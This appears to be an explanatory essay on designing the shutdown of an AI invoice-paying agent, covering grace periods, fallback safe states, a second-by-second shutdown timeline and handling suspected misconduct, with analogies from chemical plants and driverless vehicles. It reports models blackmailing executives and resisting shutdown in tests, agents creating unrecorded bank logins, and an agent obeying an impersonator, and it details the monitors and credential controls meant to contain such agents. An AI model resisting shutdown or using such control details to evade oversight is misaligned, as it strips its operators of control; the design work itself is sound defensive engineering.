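| "We promised payment by Friday" | Read the email that the predecessor sent |
| "The supplier is wrong about the delivery" | Read the delivery record and treat the conclusion as an opinion |
| "Next, pay the remaining invoices" | Compare the suggestion with the company's original instructions |

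The harness can check the payments against the bank's list without a model, as it can after a restore, so there is no reason to check only a sample. Reading the 20 disputes takes longer, so the successor could start with those where it is about to send money or make a promise.

The harness should also record where each claim came from, because an attacker can fake a source in the text. Shah and Kathrotia cite a test in which one planted line defeated a simple source check in most of the runs the check would otherwise have flagged. The fix was to accept a tool's result only if it matched a call the harness had made. By the same rule, if a supplier claims in an email to have the manager's approval, the harness should still record the supplier as the source after the predecessor copies the claim into its notes.

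## How much warning should an agent get? A worked shutdown

An agent that gets a warning before shutdown can finish the payment it is making, save its records and leave a note for its successor. But it can also use the time to start a helper, copy a key or rush out one more batch. People therefore disagree about how much warning is safe.

Some of the disagreement comes from using one word for both notice and the grace period. Notice is the time between announcing a shutdown and carrying it out. It often lasts weeks and is given mainly to people. The grace period is the time between the stop request and the forced stop. It usually lasts seconds or minutes, and the agent's software uses it. A company can give long notice but a short grace period, or the reverse.

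### What the four views recommend

People who hold the first view see a grace period as a delay allowed for the sake of the work. It may be useful, but when it ends the agent is forced to stop, whatever it has done by then. On the second view, warning is nearly unnecessary because the builders have prepared the agent to lose power at any moment, so a grace period saves only the step in progress.

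On the third view, an agent with no preference about staying on won't use a warning to resist. It may not use the warning well either. Hudson's example agent spends its last minute preparing payments it will almost certainly never make, so the harness would still have to do the closing work.

The fourth view favours long notice, perhaps with an interview for the model. This need not conflict with the first view, because a provider can interview the model in a separate session without telling the copy that holds the company's bank key.

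Some evidence suggests that advance knowledge of a shutdown is dangerous. In the blackmail scenarios of Lynch and colleagues, five leading models blackmailed the executive who planned to shut them down in 79% to 96% of runs, according to Perez, though they had no harmless alternative. Perez also cites a benchmark of ordinary situations in which resisting shutdown was among the rarer kinds of misbehaviour, at about 16%. Neither result shows how much difference an extra minute or day of warning makes. A warning can also backfire for reasons other than self-preservation, as when Kimi hurried because its budget was nearly exhausted.

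In all these cases, the model could still act after it received the warning. The company can change that by blocking the agent from starting anything new before telling it about the stop.

### Stopping where a sudden halt is dangerous

The same problem is more dangerous in a chemical plant, where a reactor may hold hot material under pressure in the middle of a reaction. Perez describes how engineers define the safe state and the order of shutdown in advance. If a measurement crosses a set threshold, an automatic system closes valves and brings the plant to the safe state. Relief valves and physical containment limit the damage if that fails. In a common design, a loss of power or signal also drives the process towards the safe state without anyone having to make a decision.

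The shutdown system needs protection too. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware designed to reprogram the plant's safety controllers. They discovered the malware, later named Triton, only because it had accidentally shut the plant down. Similarly, the invoice agent shouldn't be able to edit the program that stops it.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines a similar concept for driverless vehicles, the "minimal risk condition", as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. The vehicle has to stop in the safest possible place. It should aim to brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared, though it may brake harder after a severe failure. At that rate, stopping from 50 km/h takes about 3.5 seconds and 24 metres. The stopping time depends on the vehicle's speed and braking rate, and a company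 can work out an agent's grace period in much the same way.

The manoeuvre may have to work with damaged equipment, so the basic versions are simple. ISO's standard *Intelligent transport systems* (2024) starts with stopping in a straight line and within the lane. A vehicle in better condition can do more. Proposed wording for the United Nations' rules, summarised by the regulation tracker GlobalAutoRegs, lists the road's shoulder and the nearest parking spot as other possible places to stop. *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* argues for a hierarchy of safe states because systems can fail to different degrees.

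Even a complete stop can cause problems. Cities have reported driverless vehicles that stopped when uncertain and then blocked traffic or emergency crews. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) therefore distinguishes the state a failing driving system can still reach from the state it should reach, given the rest of the vehicle and the road. Without that distinction, a manufacturer could count a stop in a fast lane as a success because its software couldn't manage anything better. In a comment listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the engineering association SAE pointed out that the UN text doesn't require manufacturers to report a vehicle that reaches its safe state in an unsafe place.

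For the invoice agent, the company could define three safe states in advance:

| Safe state | What is true when the agent stops | What has to be working |
|---|---|---|
| Full | The bank has settled every payment, the records are complete and the successor has a note | The model, the harness and the bank connection |
| Reduced | Any open payment has the status "unknown", nobody can pay that invoice again, and the records are complete | The harness |
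| Minimum | No new payment can leave, and the gateway's log shows what the agent sent | The gateway |

The company aims for the first and falls back to the others. The minimum has to hold even after a power failure, and an expiring lease ensures that it does. Suppliers will keep writing in all three cases, so the mailbox should also have an automatic reply that names a person to contact. Otherwise suppliers could be left waiting for an answer from an agent that has stopped.

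### Why 30 seconds is too short and 120 is enough

Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software in containers, gives software 30 seconds to shut down by default, according to its *Pod Lifecycle* documentation. That is plenty for a web server that answers each request in a fraction of a second. The invoice agent's steps take up to 90 seconds, mostly spent waiting for the bank, and a checkpoint takes 5 seconds.

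In the worst case, the stop request arrives just as a step begins, and with a 30-second grace period the supervisor kills the agent 60 seconds before the step would have ended. If every step took the full 90 seconds and the request came at a random moment, the time left in the step would be equally likely to be anything from 0 to 90 seconds. In 60 cases out of 90, the step would still be running when the grace period ended. In another 5, it would end too late for the checkpoint. The remaining 25, or about 28%, would be clean stops.

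With 120 seconds, even the worst case fits. The step ends by second 90 and the checkpoint by second 95, which leaves 25 seconds for other closing work. In general, the grace period G should satisfy

G ≥ S + C + H,

where S is the longest possible step, C the time for a checkpoint and H the time for everything else.

S has to be a limit that the harness enforces. An average of 40 seconds doesn't help if one call to the bank can take ten minutes. Engineers also easily forget H. Google Cloud's *Kubernetes best practices* explains that the clean-up routine an engineer can add runs inside the grace period, and that Kubernetes doesn't wait for it to finish. A 40-second routine would leave the agent only 80 seconds.

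A longer grace period doesn't delay a normal shutdown, because Kubernetes moves on as soon as the program exits. But an agent that is stuck or uncooperative keeps running for the whole period. Two minutes seems about right for this job, since ten would mostly give a faulty agent more time to run.

### The shutdown on day 18

Suppose the provider will retire the model at midnight at the end of day 18, and the company starts the shutdown at noon. The agent has paid 540 of the 900 invoices. It has sent payment 541, for $3,100, and is waiting for the bank to confirm it. Of the other 359 invoices, 20 are in dispute.

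| Latest time | Step | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Stop new work | Controller, gateway and harness |
| 1 second | Authenticate the request | Harness |
| 90 seconds | Settle or mark payment 541 | Harness |
| 95 seconds | Save the state | Harness |
| 115 seconds | Write the handoff | Harness, with a few lines from the model |
| 120 seconds | Revoke the credentials | Controller |
| 120 seconds | Force the stop | Supervisor |
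| About 10 minutes | Confirm the stop | Operator |
| After that | Start the successor with read-only checks | Harness, successor and finance manager |

If one step finishes early, the next can start at once. The old model has one small job in this list, and no later step depends on how well it does that job.

#### Stopping new work and checking the request

The controller tells the gateway to refuse new payments and emails. The harness starts no further steps and then checks the signature on the stop request. The agent can pause before the request is verified because the check takes less than a second, and if the signature is invalid, the agent carries on. Under the automated parking rules in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), a vehicle that only appears to leave its permitted area because of a brief positioning error may likewise continue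 immediately. Repeated forgeries should still alert somebody, because an attacker could use them to slow the agent down.

The check belongs in the harness because models can be too trusting. Perez cites a case in which a stranger changed his display name to that of an agent's owner and told the agent to shut down. The agent did so, deleted its files and handed over its administrator privileges.

If the harness has frozen or a helper ignores the pause, the gateway still blocks the payments. The company is therefore in the minimum safe state before anyone tells the model about the shutdown.

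#### Settling payment 541

The harness looks up payment 541 with the bank by its idempotency key, without resending the payment or relying on the model's account of what happened. If the bank confirms the payment, the harness records it as paid. If the bank rejects it, the invoice goes back on the unpaid list.

If the bank hasn't responded by second 90, the harness marks the payment "unknown" and locks the invoice so that nobody, including the successor, can pay it. The controller has its own read-only login at the bank, so it can keep checking the payment's status after the agent has shut down. It would do the same if the harness crashed.

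While the harness waits for the bank, it doesn't call the model, so the model isn't running and can't interfere with this step.

#### Saving the state and writing the handoff

The harness saves its records outside the container. Bengio and colleagues advise cloud platforms to clear a session's state and memory when it ends, which is good for privacy and security but would destroy a handoff note stored only in the agent's workspace. If the save fails, the company can use the previous checkpoint and the gateway's log.

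The harness writes most of the handoff itself, then gives the model 20 seconds to add anything about the disputes that is missing from the agent's existing notes. The harness doesn't tell the model about the shutdown until this call, and it provides no tools, so the model can produce text but can't act.

The wording and position of the message may matter. Perez reports that in Palisade's tests, most models resisted shutdown more when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt (the standing instructions the harness sends with every request) than when it was in the user's message. A priority rule in the system prompt may therefore not be enough, so the harness should repeat it in the stop message.

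If the model returns an argument or nonsense, or runs out of time, the harness leaves its part of the note blank. The successor then has to read the original emails about 20 disputes, which is tedious but possible. A company that wants a fuller note should have the agent update one every day as part of its ordinary work. Daily notes also avoid giving the agent a last chance to influence its successor when it has the most reason to try.

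#### Cutting access and ending the processes

At second 115, the controller starts revoking the credentials of the agent and its helpers. It cancels the nightly payment run and the weekly reminders, or assigns them to the successor. It then looks for accounts that nobody recorded, like those OpenAI's agents created in July.

At second 120, the supervisor kills the container even if one of the services hasn't yet confirmed that a key no longer works. The controller can finish revoking keys afterwards.

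#### Confirming the stop

The agent may still be running two minutes after the request. According to Kubernetes' *Termination of Pods*, if the service that manages containers on a machine restarts while it is waiting for a program to exit, the full grace period begins again. A restart at second 110 would let the agent run until second 230. Kubernetes also marks programs as failed when their machine loses its connection to Kubernetes, even though they may still be running.

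The operator checks that the agent's processes have stopped and tests that the old keys no longer work. The controller stopped renewing the agent's 10-minute lease at noon, so the last lease expires by 12:10. That night, somebody should check that the old payment run didn't start. If anything is still active, the operator shuts down the machine, then asks the cloud company or the model's provider to suspend the account.

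#### Starting the successor

The successor begins with permission to read but not to pay or send email. Similarly, European rules let a driverless vehicle leave its minimal risk condition only after an operator or the vehicle's own checks confirm that the cause of the stop is gone.

The harness first compares the agent's payment records with the bank's, as it would after a restore. The new model then reads the disputes and, without seeing the earlier decisions, decides how it would handle, say, ten invoices the company has already settled. Ten invoices are too few to catch rare mistakes, but they should be enough to catch a model that misreads the purchase orders.

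Suppose the successor gets three of the ten wrong. The old model remains available until midnight, so the company can give the old agent new credentials, restore it from the checkpoint and let it work for the rest of the day while somebody fixes the problem. If the old model is gone, people have to pay the urgent invoices themselves. That is why it's better to start at noon than at 11:58 pm, and better still to start a week earlier.

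The manager can also allow limited exceptions. Under the European rules, an operator may have a stopped vehicle move at up to 6 km/h to a better place nearby. In the invoice case, if a payment is due before the successor has passed its checks, the manager could approve that single payment on the day it is due. Once the successor passes, it can start with a low payment limit.

### When the warning should shrink

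| | Planned retirement | Urgent fault | Suspected misconduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | The provider retires the model | The agent misreads a supplier's new invoice format | The agent has created a second login at the bank |
| Notice to people | Weeks | Minutes | Only to those who carry out the stop |
| Grace period | 120 seconds | 120 seconds if the harness works properly, otherwise none | None |
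| First action | Refuse new payments | Refuse new payments | Revoke every credential and cut the network connection |
| Note from the old model | Yes | Only to help find the fault | No |
| Before a successor starts | Read-only checks | The same, after somebody has fixed the fault | The same, after an investigation |

Planned retirement allows the most warning, though nearly all of it should go to people. The finance manager can use several weeks to test the new model, but the agent gains little from knowing the date three weeks ahead.

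A provider can also withdraw a model with no usable notice, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June. If that happened to the invoice agent, the harness could still settle payment 541, save the records and write its part of the handoff. The handoff would lack only the model's few lines, which is a good reason to give the model so little to do.

#### An urgent fault

When a fault is the reason for the shutdown, the risk of waiting depends on what the agent can still do. If it can still upload a batch of 30 payments averaging $2,400, two more minutes could cost $72,000, while killing it immediately leaves one open payment for somebody to look up. If the gateway already blocks new payments, waiting two minutes adds little risk, and it is better to let the step finish. But if the harness itself is faulty, nobody can rely on it to close down properly, so the supervisor should kill it at once.

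A similar distinction applies to automated driving. The Department for Transport's *Safe Use of Automated Lane Keeping System (ALKS)* (2020) describes a British government consultation on a system that steers a car in slow motorway traffic. The system normally prompts the driver to take over and brings the car to a safe stop only if the driver doesn't respond. After a severe failure, it can start the stop without waiting for the driver.

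#### Suspected misconduct

If the company suspects that the agent is working against it, the agent learns from any warning what to hide and how long it has to hide it. The European parking rules are again a parallel, since they require a vehicle to go directly to its minimal risk condition when it recognises misuse or damage.

The controller revokes the credentials and cuts the network connection first, because helpers on other machines could otherwise continue. The operator then freezes the agent's machine, copies its files and memory, and kills it. The agent can't act while frozen, so the copying gives it no extra time. The controller asks the bank to hold payment 541 if it still can. The operator also turns off automatic deletion. AWS advises customers to let old checkpoints expire and to delete them once a job is complete, which is sensible in general but could destroy evidence here.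 The successor should work from the bank's records and the original emails, while investigators keep the old agent's notes.

The company may get some warning even though the agent gets none. In one study that Perez cites, a simple monitor detected about 95% of violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. At up to 90 seconds a step, that is as much as five and a half minutes, which is ample time to revoke a bank key. This is only one study, though, and an agent that knew about the monitor might behave differently.

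Someone still has to be willing to act on an alert that may be wrong. After a refinery fire in 2012, California required employers to let any employee recommend a shutdown on safety grounds, and to give the qualified operator in charge of the unit the authority to order one. A company could go further with its invoice agent by letting any bookkeeper block new payments, while allowing only the finance manager or the security team to end the run. If it turns out that the IT department set up the second bank login, the manager issues new keys, the agent resumes from its last checkpoint, and the suppliers get their money an hour or two late.
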